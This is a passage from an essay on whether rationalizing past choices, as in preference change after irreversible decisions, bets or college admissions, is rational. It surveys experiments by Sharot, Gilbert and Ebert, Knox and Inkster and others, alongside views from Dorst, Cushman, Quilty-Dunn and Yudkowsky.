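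Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, tested whether the change was still there about three years later. Students in London rated destinations as in the earlier blind-choice experiment, but then chose hypothetically between pairs whose names they could see. When 19 students chose between places they had rated equally, their ratings of the chosen places rose within minutes (*d* = 1.64). Nine of them rated the destinations again at the follow-up, and the increase remained (*d* = 1.34). Ratings of the rejected places didn't fall significantly at either time.

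These effects are much larger than the average of 0.40 from the corrected experiments, partly because each student's score is an average over many choices, which removes much of the random variation and so makes *d* larger. The ratings themselves rose by less than half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. The figures also include measurement error. To estimate how much, Sharot and colleagues asked people for whom a computer had picked destinations to make their own choices at the end of the study. Nine did so, and their ratings of the places they would later choose had already risen in the first session, although by less than the choosers' ratings.

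This correction may be too small. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that when people chose between the same two snacks twice in one session, they were less likely to repeat their choice if more trials came in between. If tastes drift that quickly, a choice of holiday made three years later is poor evidence of what someone liked in the first session. Sharot and colleagues also suggest that people may have remembered their last rating, so the change might last only in those who rated the places again soon after choosing.

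A lasting change doesn't require a choice, either. In *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*, researchers trained people to respond to some items and not others, without rewarding them. One group then chose the trained items about 56% of the time (odds of 1.25 to 1), and the odds were almost the same three months later. In a second group, which saw a different kind of cue, the preference had disappeared after a month. Attention might therefore explain some of what looks like an effect of choosing. Sharot and colleagues partly ruled this out by showing that people didn't rate a place higher after pressing a button to indicate that the computer had picked it.

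Other changes fade sooner. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that misleading people about which face they had chosen had no effect on their ratings of the faces two weeks later. The holiday ratings were also only predictions of enjoyment, and someone can believe for three years that she would love Greece without getting any enjoyment from it.

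### Living with the chosen option

Sharot and colleagues mention evidence that experience undoes part of the change. Vroom and Deci (1971) followed business-school graduates into the jobs they had chosen. The graduates rated their employers lower during the first year, and the ratings stayed low for the next two and a half years, but the graduates still thought less of the employers they had turned down. This suggests that their enthusiasm came partly from overestimating how much they would like the jobs. If they had acquired a taste for the work, doing it should not have disappointed them so much.

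However, some disappointment is to be expected even if choosing changes nothing. Suppose two jobs are both worth 6 to a graduate, but her estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. She takes the job with the higher estimate. That estimate is 7 unless both are too low, so on average it is

0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5.

When she starts work, she finds that the job is worth 6, so her rating falls by half a point. She never works at the other firm, so nothing corrects her estimate of the job there.

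Rationalizing could have helped her even if the job disappointed her. Suppose she talked herself into expecting an 8 and the job turned out to be worth 6.5, when it would have been worth only 6 if she had stayed lukewarm. Her forecast was 1.5 too high, but she is still 0.5 better off. To measure that gain, researchers would need to compare her with similar people who did the same job without rationalizing.

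Ritov came closer to such a comparison in three experiments with small gifts such as desk organizers. *The effect of time on pleasure with chosen outcomes* (2006) reports that people's pleasure in a gift they had chosen fell over four to eight weeks, while pleasure in a randomly assigned gift did not. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference, since both groups had time to get used to their gifts. The results fit the idea that people keep comparing what they chose with what they gave up, which would make them regret their choice. But people also tend to choose gifts they have overrated, as the graduate did with her job. This could also explain the difference, since gifts assigned at random aren't selected this way.

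Coppin and colleagues measured enjoyment more directly, by asking people to rate smells while smelling them. In their first experiment, 41 students rated eight smells, chose between pairs of them and rated them all again. When students had liked two smells about equally, they rated the one they chose as more pleasant than before and the one they rejected as less pleasant, both immediately after choosing and a week later. In a second experiment, 35 students again rated the smells they chose as more pleasant than before, even when they had forgotten which ones they chose. A week later, students in both experiments made the same choice about 80% of the time, whether or not they remembered their original choice.

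Students with fixed tastes would also repeat their choices, so these two experiments can't show whether choosing changed what students liked or only reflected it. Coppin and colleagues therefore ran a third, in which the choice could not reflect what people already liked. They modelled it on a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, which randomly assigned people to a mild or a severe initiation and found that the severe one made them like a dull group more. In this third experiment, too, choosing affected how pleasant people found the odours, and the effect lasted. This is the best evidence that a choice can improve an experience itself, although smelling a felt-tip pen is very different from spending four years at college.

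### Decisions people can't reverse

Unlike most of these people, the student couldn't change his situation. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) argue in *Decisions and Revisions* that people first try to change an outcome they dislike, and that their "psychological immune system", as Dorst also called it, starts to work only when they can't. They cite a finding by Lyubomirsky and Ross that high-school students become acutely aware of a college's weaknesses when it rejects them.

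To test the idea, Gilbert and Ebert taught a photography course to 64 Harvard students. Each student printed two of their own photographs and gave one up. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while others had to make a final decision. Among the 25 students whose later ratings they analysed, those who couldn't swap came to favour the print they had kept more strongly than those who could. The difference remained about six days after the swapping deadline, though it then fell just short of statistical significance. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, didn't expect the chance to swap to matter.

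Students who knew their decision was final might simply have chosen more carefully. So in a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert let students choose between two art posters before telling them whether they could exchange their pick. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students who couldn't exchange it had moved it up their rankings by about 0.7 places on average, while the 15 who could hadn't moved it up at all.

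Because Gilbert and Ebert assigned the two conditions at random after the choice, neither selection nor familiarity should explain this result. But everyone had chosen a poster, so the difference shows the effect of being stuck with something rather than choosing it. This fits Laurin's work on imposed changes and makes the experiment more relevant to the student, who was stuck with WashU. The experiment is less informative about happiness, since a poster's rank after 15 minutes is weak evidence of how much someone will enjoy having it on the wall.

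When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their posters. If people don't foresee that commitment will make them like something more, they can't plan for this benefit. They may even pay for the right to return something when having that right makes them enjoy it less.

Such a right can still be worth having. Suppose a car will fail to suit its buyer with probability *q*. It is worth 6 to her if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and returning it would leave her with 3. If the sale is final, she will learn to like the car a little more, which adds 1 in either case. Buying it with a right of return is then worth

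6(1 − q) + 3q = 6 − 3q,

and a final sale is worth

6(1 − q) + 1 = 7 − 6q.

The final sale is better only if *q* is below one third. Gilbert and Ebert also accept that people who know little about a job or a spouse may be better off keeping the option to leave.

Most later research has also found that people are less satisfied when they can change their minds, and a review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, calls the evidence unequivocal. However, some of this evidence concerns satisfaction with hypothetical choices. In *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked 130 students in Shanghai to pick a manager for a fictional company from three résumés. Those who could revise their decision became less satisfied with it, although only three did revise it. They also thought more about how things might have gone with another candidate. But they never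 had to work with the person they picked, and they knew before choosing that they could change their minds, which was also a weakness of the photography course experiment.

### Votes, teammates and jobs

Elections provide evidence about decisions with real consequences. Voters differ from nonvoters, but researchers can avoid much of this problem by using the voting age, since date of birth doesn't depend on political opinions. *Sticking with Your Vote* (Washington and Mullainathan, 2009) compared young Americans who had been old enough to vote in a presidential election with similar people who had been too young. Two years later, opinions of the president were two to three times as polarized among those who had been old enough.

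Elinder (2009), in *Correcting Mistakes*, reports that among people who identified with the president's party, those who had been eligible rated the president almost 10 points higher. Only about 48% of the eligible group had voted. If voting caused the whole difference, its effect on those who voted would be about

10 / 0.48 ≈ 21 points.

But people who are allowed to vote may also follow the campaign more closely, so some of the difference could come from what they learned.

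Elinder repeated the comparison using surveys from Sweden and the United States that measured attitudes just before the next election, and found no effect of having been able to vote. Turnout among first-time voters in Sweden was between 79% and 89%, so non-voters would have diluted any effect much less there. Perhaps the earlier change had faded, or news from the campaign had outweighed it. People may also have stopped needing to defend their old vote once they were about to cast a new one, which would fit the results for photographs and posters. Coming to admire the president does not change the policies a voter gets, and none of these surveys measured whether voters were happier.

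*Performance, Knowledge Acquisition and Satisfaction in Self-selected Groups* (2024) describes a classroom experiment in which students who chose their teammates were much more satisfied with the teamwork than students in randomly formed groups. The researchers attribute most of this difference to how the groups formed rather than who was in them, and they found no significant effect of a group's mix of genders or home regions. But friends tend to choose each other, and gender and region are poor guides to who was friends with whom. The students may have been happier because they got teammates they already liked, which is a good reason to let people choose but doesn't show that choosing changed what they wanted.

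Another difficulty is that some of the comfort may come from a false belief about the past. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive Illusions*, followed graduating students through a year of looking for work, and argue that people benefit from an illusion that their preferences have stayed the same. The student doesn't need that illusion, since he can remember that he wanted to go to Pomona.

Recent laboratory work has done little to settle whether the benefit lasts, because it still relies mainly on ratings taken shortly before and after a choice. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, from 2026, describes the spreading of those ratings as the key measurement. The student's case for putting away the Pomona brochure is still fairly good, because he gives up almost nothing by doing so and people seem to grow fonder of what they can't exchange. But the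 evidence for a real gain in enjoyment comes from small pleasures over days or weeks. Nobody has measured *r* for anything like four years at a college, so he would need some other reason to make a large or lasting sacrifice for the sake of liking WashU more.

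## Whether a past choice is evidence about what to value

The student would have such a reason if WashU had suited him all along and his change of heart was a sign of it. Dorst thinks people sometimes learn from their own behaviour in this way. A mutual friend once introduced him to a man he calls Charlie, who was gracious and seemed interested in other people. Dorst could remember only good things about their meetings, but he liked Charlie less and less, and eventually avoided him altogether. If asked why, he would have said that they just didn't get along. Years later he heard that Charlie was unreliable and insincere, and had treated some people, especially women, very badly. Dorst believes he had unconsciously picked up on this, so it made sense to look for reasons to avoid Charlie before he knew of any.

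How much he could reasonably conclude depends on whom he tends to avoid. Suppose that one in five people who seem as nice as Charlie are bad friends, and that Dorst ends up avoiding 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. When he notices that he is avoiding someone like this, the probability that the person is a bad friend is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6,

up from 0.2. If he avoided good and bad friends equally often, perhaps because some of each reminded him of a teacher he disliked, the probability would stay at 0.2.

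This defence differs from the expected-value argument. Listening to the soundtrack made the musical more enjoyable, whereas avoiding Charlie only gave Dorst evidence of what Charlie was already like. The two defences can therefore disagree. If a woman tosses a coin to choose between a toaster and a coffee-maker, the result is no evidence of which would suit her, but she will still enjoy her breakfasts more if she grows fond of the one she gets. If she instead chooses the toaster because of an accurate hunch that the coffee-maker would disappoint her, she has a good reason to think less of the coffee-maker, which the expected-value argument hardly gives her.

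### Learning from instincts, norms and habits

Dorst takes the idea from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who gives it a more general basis. People choose some actions by reasoning from what they believe and want, but instincts, habits and social norms also affect what they do without such reasoning. These influences are usually beneficial, because natural selection shaped the instincts, reward and punishment shaped the habits, and cultural evolution shaped the norms.

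In Cushman's example, an infant crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge by instinct alone, without yet believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid falling. But it may then form the beliefs and desires that would have made pulling back sensible. If it comes to believe that heights are dangerous, it can use this belief later when it has no instinct to guide it. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" because the belief is true but wasn't why the infant pulled back.

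Cushman thinks the same can happen with norms. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A mother who had only been following the custom might conclude that the seafood is dangerous, and then keep it away from her baby and from sick people too. However, Dahl and Waltzer point out in a commentary on the article that most of the mothers in the original study already believed the seafood was risky, so they are a poor example of people who act first and find reasons later.

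We make a similar inference about other people when we see someone walk to the fridge and conclude that they want food and think there is some inside. If *a* is an action, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might lie behind it, then by Bayes' rule

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b).

The probability that someone had certain desires and beliefs, given what they did, is proportional to how likely those desires and beliefs would make the action, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake without knowing why. She could explain this by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either would be a good reason to recoil, but she already knows that animals can't use crossbows, so the first explanation is more probable. Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning *inverse reinforcement learning* and use it to help machines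 infer people's goals from their behaviour.

Cushman calls rationalization rational in two senses. It benefits people on average, and it approximates a sound inference, although people may do it by much simpler means than Bayes' rule. By benefit he means biological fitness, and he leaves it to philosophers to decide whether this is the kind of improvement they want. The difference between fitness and other benefits may not matter much for beliefs, since knowing that heights are dangerous is useful whatever one's aims are. It matters more for desires. A man who instinctively hits back when someone insults him might conclude that he values revenge. This desire may have helped his ancestors have more children, but he could still be better off without it.

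### Dissonance and self-perception

In a famous 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else it was fun. When the experimenters later asked what they really thought, the people who had received $1 rated the task as more enjoyable, by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception and Cushman's theory explain this differently:

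| Theory | What someone does after taking $1 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Feels uncomfortable about lying for so little, and tries to relieve the discomfort | Her opinion of the task |
| Self-perception | Reasons that she would hardly have said it for $1 unless she meant it | Her idea of what her opinion is |
| Cushman's theory | Works out what would have made it sensible to say, and adopts that view | Her opinion of the task |

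Bem thought people can't directly observe what causes their behaviour, so they infer their own attitudes much as an onlooker would. Cushman agrees with much of this, but thinks people's attitudes really do change, because people are more likely to choose an item again once they have chosen it. He also accepts that dissonance is unpleasant and leads people to rationalize. But he objects that this explanation is like saying people eat because they are hungry, without explaining why hunger evolved.

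Quilty-Dunn (2022), in *Unconscious Rationalization*, groups Cushman's theory with Bem's and argues against both. He cites an experiment by Zanna and Cooper, who gave people a placebo and told them it would make them uncomfortable. They didn't change their attitudes, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This is a problem for Bem, since an onlooker's inference doesn't depend on anyone feeling uncomfortable. It is less of a problem for Cushman, who could say that discomfort prompts people to look for an explanation.

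The boring task is a different problem for Cushman. People said it was fun because an experimenter had asked them to, so what they said was not evidence that the task had hidden merit. Altay and Mercier object that in all the standard dissonance experiments, people end up with less accurate beliefs. They think people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations, and cite evidence that people do it less when they have acted in private.

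### Whether people are protecting their self-image

Quilty-Dunn's own explanation, which he first set out in *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful* (2020), is that people are defending their belief that they are competent, moral and stable. Someone who has spent an hour on a pointless task might unconsciously reason as follows:

1. I am smart.
2. Smart people freely choose to do only what is worthwhile.
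3. I freely chose to do this task.
4. So the task must be worthwhile.

On Bem's theory, she doesn't need the first step, so Quilty-Dunn looks at what happens when people lose confidence in it. In a 1964 experiment by Glass, people who gave someone electric shocks came to like that person less, but not if false results from a personality test had just lowered their self-esteem. This fits Quilty-Dunn's explanation, but it may fit Cushman's too. If test results lead you to think you are irrational and immoral, your having hurt someone is weaker evidence that they deserved it.

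Studies of meat-eaters are harder for Cushman to explain. Quilty-Dunn describes one in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less likely than people who had eaten cashews to think that cows have various mental abilities. They presumably already knew that they ate beef, so they learned almost nothing from eating one more piece. In another study, meat-eaters read a story that mentioned in passing that a character was vegetarian, and they became less convinced that animals have emotions, though they hadn't done anything that could have taught them this. When the vegetarian in the story often lapsed, readers became more convinced that giving up meat is too difficult, so they seem to have believed whatever gave them the best excuse.

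Quilty-Dunn thinks this process is irrational but keeps people motivated when life goes badly or they have behaved badly. Dorst, who has debated the subject with him, calls Quilty-Dunn's view "less rosy", but the practical part of Dorst's argument would still hold if Quilty-Dunn were right. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones describe another benefit that doesn't depend on true beliefs. A person who stops wavering can carry out a decision more effectively, even if the alternative would have been slightly better.

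D'Cruz is less optimistic about the practical benefits of rationalizing. In *Rationalization and self-sabotage*, he imagines a scientist whose colleagues tell her that her research is fundamentally unsound. She decides that they can't understand such original ideas, and carries on. If she half knows that this is a story, she may drop it when she comes up for tenure, but if she really believes it, she may carry on and lose the career she wanted. D'Cruz accepts that people can also extract useful information from their behaviour. Whether rationalizing helps on average depends on how often they do that rather than deceive themselves, which nobody knows. Saxe and Nettle suggest a way to test Cushman's claim. If he is right, training people to rationalize should improve their later plans, and preventing them from rationalizing should make their plans worse.

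Ellis and Schwitzgebel object that Cushman has left out what people usually mean by "rationalization." In their example, from *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Dana buys a newspaper and receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. At first she thinks she got lucky. Then she tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, and that he once sold her a damp one. She keeps the money, although she would have thought it plainly wrong for anyone else to do so. If a friend persuaded her that the damp newspaper was irrelevant, she would probably find another reason, because her real reason was the money.

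Dana made her excuses for keeping the money before she walked away, so she had no past action to learn from. Even afterwards, she could learn from her action only that she wanted the money, which she already knew. Cushman could reply that his theory is only about what people do after they act. But many people also make excuses after they act, and those who acted out of self-interest have no more to learn from their action than Dana did.

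### Counting the same reason twice

A choice can also mislead someone who did have good reasons for it. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka give the example of a man who walks his dog along the road instead of the river, partly because of influences he isn't aware of. Suppose his conscious reasons favour the river by 1 point, but an instinct counts against it by 2, so he takes the road by a margin of 1. To make sense of this choice, he develops a fear of the river strong enough that his conscious reasons now favour the road by 1. But he still has the instinct, so tomorrow he will favour the road by 3 points. If he explains that choice in the same way, he will favour the road by 5 the day after, because each explanation counts the same instinct again.

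He could avoid this by remembering that his fear and his instinct are the same warning. The fear is still useful for decisions the instinct doesn't affect, such as telling a neighbour where to walk. But it shouldn't make him any more reluctant to go near the river himself.

Habits raise a similar problem. Berthelette and Kalbach argue that when a habit works as intended, the person already has the beliefs and desires that explain it. Someone who switches on the light when entering a dark room wants to see and knows what the switch does. If the light wakes a sleeping baby, they will just say they forgot the baby was there. Cushman's best reply is that people often forget their reasons but keep the habit. If all someone remembers about a restaurant is that they always used to go there, they can reasonably infer that the food was good.

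The same applies to deliberate choices. Suppose a woman chooses a toaster because she eats toast every morning and never drinks coffee. She has already taken these reasons into account, so having chosen the toaster gives her no reason to value it more. Her choice is new evidence only if something she hadn't consciously considered affected it. This is most likely when her conscious reasons were evenly balanced, which could explain why people's ratings change more after close choices. But dissonance theory also predicts this pattern, and measurement error would produce it too.

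Something irrelevant may tip a close choice. In an experiment by Wilson and Nisbett, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but gave other reasons for their preference. A shopper who concluded that the right-hand pair was better made would have been wrong. Stafford suggests that the shoppers may not have been confused about their reasons, since it can be sensible to give an implausible answer when a psychologist asks an impossible question. Even so, their choices were not evidence that one pair was better.

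### Choices that carry no information

Blind choices are a cleaner test of Cushman's theory. The picks in the holiday experiment did not depend on the destinations, so by Bayes' rule people should not have changed their minds about the destinations. Cushman himself lists the experiment among the cases that look "stubbornly irrational".

The participants have a partial excuse, because the experimenters led them to think that unconscious decisions are meaningful. Suppose a woman has no idea whether she would prefer Greece or Thailand, but thinks that her unconscious choices match her deeper wishes 60% of the time. If she believes she unconsciously chose Greece, she should be 60% confident that she would prefer it. Her inference is reasonable, although the experimenters gave her a false premise. Dahl and Waltzer also doubt that such a small change in people's ratings counts as a gross error.

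The children who picked a toy out of a stocking without looking had no such reason to treat their choice as evidence, because nobody told them it would reflect which colour they liked. If they came to think less of the toy they had left behind, they were applying a rule that usually works to a case where it doesn't. Cushman expects people to make some errors of this kind, but he also thinks they can ignore behaviour that was obviously a mistake. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake needn't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Cushman leaves open how people decide what to ignore, so it is hard to say whether the children's behaviour counts against the theory.

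The theory fits better with the holiday experiment, in which people didn't change their ratings after a computer had openly picked for them, since a computer's pick is no evidence of their own wishes. The experiments with swapped photographs are harder to reconcile with the theory. People who received the photograph they had rejected often came to prefer it, although their real choice was evidence that they preferred the other one. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, who have run such experiments, add that some people give reasons for the swapped choice but later go back to their original one. Others admit that they don't know why they chose as they did. These people seem to have handled the evidence better than those who invented a reason and stuck to it.

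The poster experiment distinguishes the two defences most clearly. Only the students who couldn't exchange their posters came to rank them higher, although both groups' choices were equally good evidence of their tastes, so that evidence can't explain the difference. The expected-value argument accounts for it, because liking a poster matters more to someone who can't get rid of it.

Cushman's theory may still apply to some outcomes that people didn't choose. Laurin and Jettinghoff suggest that people who come to accept an unfair society may be explaining their failure to oppose it. If so, someone who goes to a protest about unequal pay should feel less need to justify unequal pay afterwards, even if the protest achieves nothing. San Franciscans might similarly have come to approve of the bottle ban because they noticed that they hadn't objected. But their failure to object would be weak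 evidence that the ban was good, since most people don't protest against most things.

The student has even less to go on. He applied to WashU, but he already knew that in March, when he still preferred Pomona. He might learn more from his feelings than from his actions. Railton thinks people can gain information by trying to make sense of their emotions, as when someone feels uneasy around a new acquaintance and asks why. If the student had felt unexpectedly at home on a visit to WashU before any letters arrived, that would have been some evidence that it suited him. Enthusiasm that began only after Pomona rejected him is much weaker evidence, because he might have felt the same about any college that let him in.

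## Which cases fall outside rational preference change

The student doesn't need evidence that WashU suited him all along, because he can enjoy it without drawing any conclusion about Pomona. But people who rationalize often do draw conclusions, or make excuses, and Dorst's argument doesn't justify everything they do.

### Alice's excuse

Suppose Alice disregarded Bob and booked a week in the mountains, although she knew he would rather go to the sea. The booking was selfish, but it came before any rationalizing. She lied when she said afterwards that she thought he would have wanted it. The lie makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, but if Alice remembers why she chose the mountains, her own are unaffected. Her fault is then moral, not epistemic as the reader who raised the case called it.

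The lie may even be practically rational. Suppose the excuse spares her a quarrel, which is worth 3 to her, but she would lose 10 if Bob found out and stopped trusting her. If *p* is the chance that he finds out, lying gains her

3 − 10p

on average, so she should lie if *p* is below 0.3. This leaves something out if she cares about honesty for its own sake, but a more selfish Alice could accept it. So could Dorst, since he insists that conduct can be rational without being moral. Expected value can therefore favour an invented reason as easily as a new preference, and a defence of preference rationalization needs something else to tell them apart.

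Alice's excuse distorts her own beliefs only if she comes to believe it. Cushman similarly thinks it is easy to explain why people present their behaviour favourably to others, and harder to explain why they convince themselves. If Alice deceives herself, she changes her mind about Bob's wishes without learning anything about them, and she will book the mountains again next year without feeling guilty.

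So far Alice hasn't changed what she wants. If she came to love the mountains during the week, that would be ordinary preference rationalization, and Bob would have little reason to object to the change, though he could still object to the booking. But she could also come to care less about what Bob wants. That preference change wouldn't require any false belief either, and she would probably enjoy her holidays more, but many people would think it worse than the lie.

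### The road not taken

A woman who took a job in Boston instead of one in Chicago says years later that she made the right choice. She may mean that her decision was sensible given what she knew, that she prefers her present life to the one she turned down, or that she would have been less satisfied in Chicago. One of Dorst's readers worried about the last claim.

Suppose she rates her life in Boston at 7 and, with the tastes she has acquired there, would rate a life in Chicago at 4. If she had moved to Chicago instead, she would have acquired other tastes and rated her life there at 8. She does prefer her present life, but she is wrong to think she would have been less satisfied with the other one. The mistake is easy to make because when she imagines Chicago, she pictures herself as she is now, missing her friends in Boston.

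She will never find out how Chicago would have gone, so the most she can reasonably believe is that she might well have been happy there too. Being certain that she would have been miserable may bring her some relief, but she can enjoy Boston without that certainty. It might also lead her to turn down another offer from the Chicago firm without looking into it. And someone who thinks all her past choices were right can't learn from the bad ones.

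### Bets on horses

In 1968 Knox and Inkster asked people at a racetrack how likely their horse was to win. They questioned 69 people who were about to place a $2 bet and 72 who had just placed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median answer was 3.48 before betting and 4.81 after, roughly the difference between a "fair" chance and a "good" one.

Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, questioned 129 bettors in Charleston, West Virginia, shortly before or immediately after they bet. Those who had already bet were again more confident. Festinger thought weightier decisions would produce more dissonance, but the researchers found no significant relationship between confidence and the size of the bet. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, got a similar result from visitors playing games of chance at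 the Canadian National Exhibition. It is harder to argue that these players had unconsciously noticed a reason for more confidence, because a game of pure chance offers no such reason.

These studies compared different people before and after betting, which could exaggerate the effect. Suppose half the people about to bet would answer 5 and half would answer 3, and half of the doubtful ones then leave without betting. The average among those who bet will be 4.33 instead of 4, although nobody has changed their mind. This probably explains little of the difference at the racetrack, since few people who have reached the betting window are likely to leave without betting.

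In *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions*, Brownstein (2003) avoided the problem by questioning the same people throughout. Participants read about the horses in a simulated race and rated each one's chances three times before betting and once afterwards. Their estimates for the horse they bet on were already rising before the bet, and rose again immediately after it. The earlier rise was larger among people who knew more about horse racing, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against it.

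Brownstein proposes that thoughts that fit together strengthen one another. Good news about a horse makes it seem more likely to win, which makes other good news about it more convincing and the merits of its rivals less convincing. But the rise before the bet might also have a simpler cause. People bet on whichever horse they have ended up favouring, so its ratings would tend to rise before the bet even if people's opinions were only drifting. Errors in the last rating before the bet could also produce some of the rise after it, as in Chen's criticism of the free-choice experiments.

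To the extent that the bet itself makes people more confident, they are making a mistake. They had already taken into account what they knew about the horses, so they learn nothing new from having bet. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* allows an exception for people who have forgotten some of the information behind a decision, but someone who has just placed a bet has had little time to forget any.

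The mistake can be expensive. Suppose a $2 ticket pays $8 if the horse wins, and a woman thinks it has a 20% chance. The ticket is worth

0.2 × 8 − 2 = −0.40

to her on average, but she buys it for fun. If buying it raises her estimate to 30%, a second ticket seems to be worth

0.3 × 8 − 2 = 0.40,

so she has a reason to buy another, and perhaps another after that. Cushman gives a simpler example of an error that spreads in this way. Someone who wants cookies and knows they are in the kitchen goes to the living room by mistake. If she then decides that the cookies must be in the living room, she has two things wrong instead of one.

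The bettor might reply that she enjoys the race more when she is confident. She could get some of the same excitement by caring more about whether her horse wins, without changing her estimate of its chances. But this wouldn't obviously be wise either, because she still doesn't know whether the horse will win, even though she can't change her bet. If caring more adds *e* to her pleasure when the horse wins and subtracts *d* when it loses, it is worthwhile only if 0.2*e* > 0.8*d*, so *e* must be more than four times *d*.

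A bettor at least soon learns the result. Once Brownstein's participants knew which horse had won, they lowered their estimates of how likely the losers had been to win, including the horse they had backed. They may have overcorrected, since losing doesn't change the chance a horse had before the race, but they had stopped defending their bet. The woman in Boston will never learn how Chicago would have turned out, so her mistake can last for the rest of her life.

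### Reasoning backwards from a conclusion

In an essay also called *Rationalization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the epistemic fault with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes bear signs that are evidence of which one it is in. A curious inquirer lists all the signs and works out that there is an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B. A clever arguer, who works for the highest bidder, first writes that the diamond is in box B and then lists the signs that favour this conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks only the inquirer is being rational. The arguer can persuade more people that the diamond is in box B, but this has no effect on where it is.

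The arguer's list is poor evidence because he would probably have found a few favourable signs wherever the diamond was. If he had a 90% chance of finding three in either case, hearing that he found three should leave his client as uncertain as before.

Yudkowsky also mentions a rule of probability, that a rational person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to have later. If *H* is the claim that the horse will win and *E* is some evidence she may or may not receive, then

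P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

A bettor may know that once she has a ticket, she will put her horse's chances at 30%, whatever else she learns. If so, she should either put them at 30% already or not let the ticket influence her. No similar rule applies to preferences. Someone who isn't hungry at ten can know that she will want lunch at one without wanting it now. Likewise, the student could consistently have preferred Pomona in March while predicting that he would prefer WashU by May. Much of the case for preference rationalization depends on this difference between preferences and beliefs.

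Starting from a conclusion doesn't seem to be a fault in itself. People go wrong when they would keep the conclusion whatever they found, or when they forget that they looked only for evidence in its favour. Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought that people could legitimately start from a conclusion. One pointed out that people often can't see how they reached a conclusion, and imagined Einstein arriving at relativity and then trying to reconstruct his reasoning so that he could check it. Another remembered a school thermometer that showed water boiling at 99.5 degrees, when the class knew it was supposed to be 100, and asked how anyone could explain this without rationalizing. Other readers answered that the school might have been above sea level or the thermometer badly marked, and that looking for the explanation that best fits the data is different from choosing data to fit an explanation.

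Suppose a woman reads two good reviews of the toaster she has just bought, skips the bad ones, and wrongly concludes that it uses half as much electricity as other toasters. She enjoys owning it more, and the mistake may cost her only a few pennies, so she may be better off. But she has no good reason for her belief, and her pleasure will last only until she looks into it. If she had instead convinced herself that the toaster could never catch fire, she might leave it on when she went out. By contrast, the person in Dorst's example, who resolves to eat more toast, can know everything about her toaster and like it just as much.

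### Conditions for a rational change

These cases suggest several conditions that a preference change might have to meet to be rational. The conditions are one way to analyse the cases, not an established list, and all of them have exceptions.

| Condition | Main standard it belongs to |
|---|---|
| The outcome is settled | Practical rationality |
| Its value depends partly on the person's attitude to it | Practical rationality |
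| The change doesn't require a false belief | Epistemic rationality |
| The change doesn't mislead or harm anyone else | Morality |
| The change doesn't make later choices worse | Practical rationality |
| The person could accept the change knowing its cause | Practical and epistemic rationality |

A settled outcome isn't strictly necessary. Someone on a six-month trial in a new job may do well to try to like it, since she is unlikely to find out whether it suits her if she spends the whole time resenting it. A final choice, like the bettor's, also isn't enough if the result is still open. Requiring a settled outcome is useful mainly because contentment is less likely to keep people from something better when nothing better is available.

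People can also have good reasons to care more about something whose value doesn't depend on their attitude. Suppose a scientist chooses to study one of two equally terrible diseases and comes to care more about curing that one. A cure would be just as valuable if she didn't care about it, but caring will make her work harder. Sometimes there is no such reason. For example, growing fond of a parachute won't help it open, though the fondness is harmless unless it leads someone to trust the parachute.

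The condition about false beliefs needs rewording. If the bettor's horse wins, her belief that it would win was true, but she still had no good reason to be so confident. A better condition would exclude beliefs that the person's evidence doesn't support. This allows for beliefs that help make themselves true. The student may come to love WashU partly because he tells himself he will, and if he knows this about himself, he has evidence for his prediction. Even the reworded condition isn't a requirement of practical rationality. A hostage who is groundlessly convinced that rescue is near may hold out longer than one who isn't, and is lucky to have the belief.

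A preference change can harm others without being irrational. A thief may come to love the painting he stole and be better off for it. He shouldn't have the painting, but his fondness for it isn't irrational. Alice's growing indifference to Bob is a practical mistake only if it makes her lose something she wants, such as his company. Misleading someone also isn't always wrong. A man might tell his aunt that he loves the vase she gave him, put it on the mantelpiece for her visits, and find after a year that he does love it, so he is no longer misleading her.

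Whether later choices get worse can depend on which preferences we judge them by. The bettor who buys a second ticket because she is overconfident has made a mistake by both her old and new standards. But if the student turns down a job in California to stay near his family, he may have done worse only by his old preferences. Even a clear loss can be worth accepting if, for example, someone pays slightly too much to renew her lease but liking her flat makes her life better every day. This condition therefore works better as one consideration to weigh than as a strict requirement.

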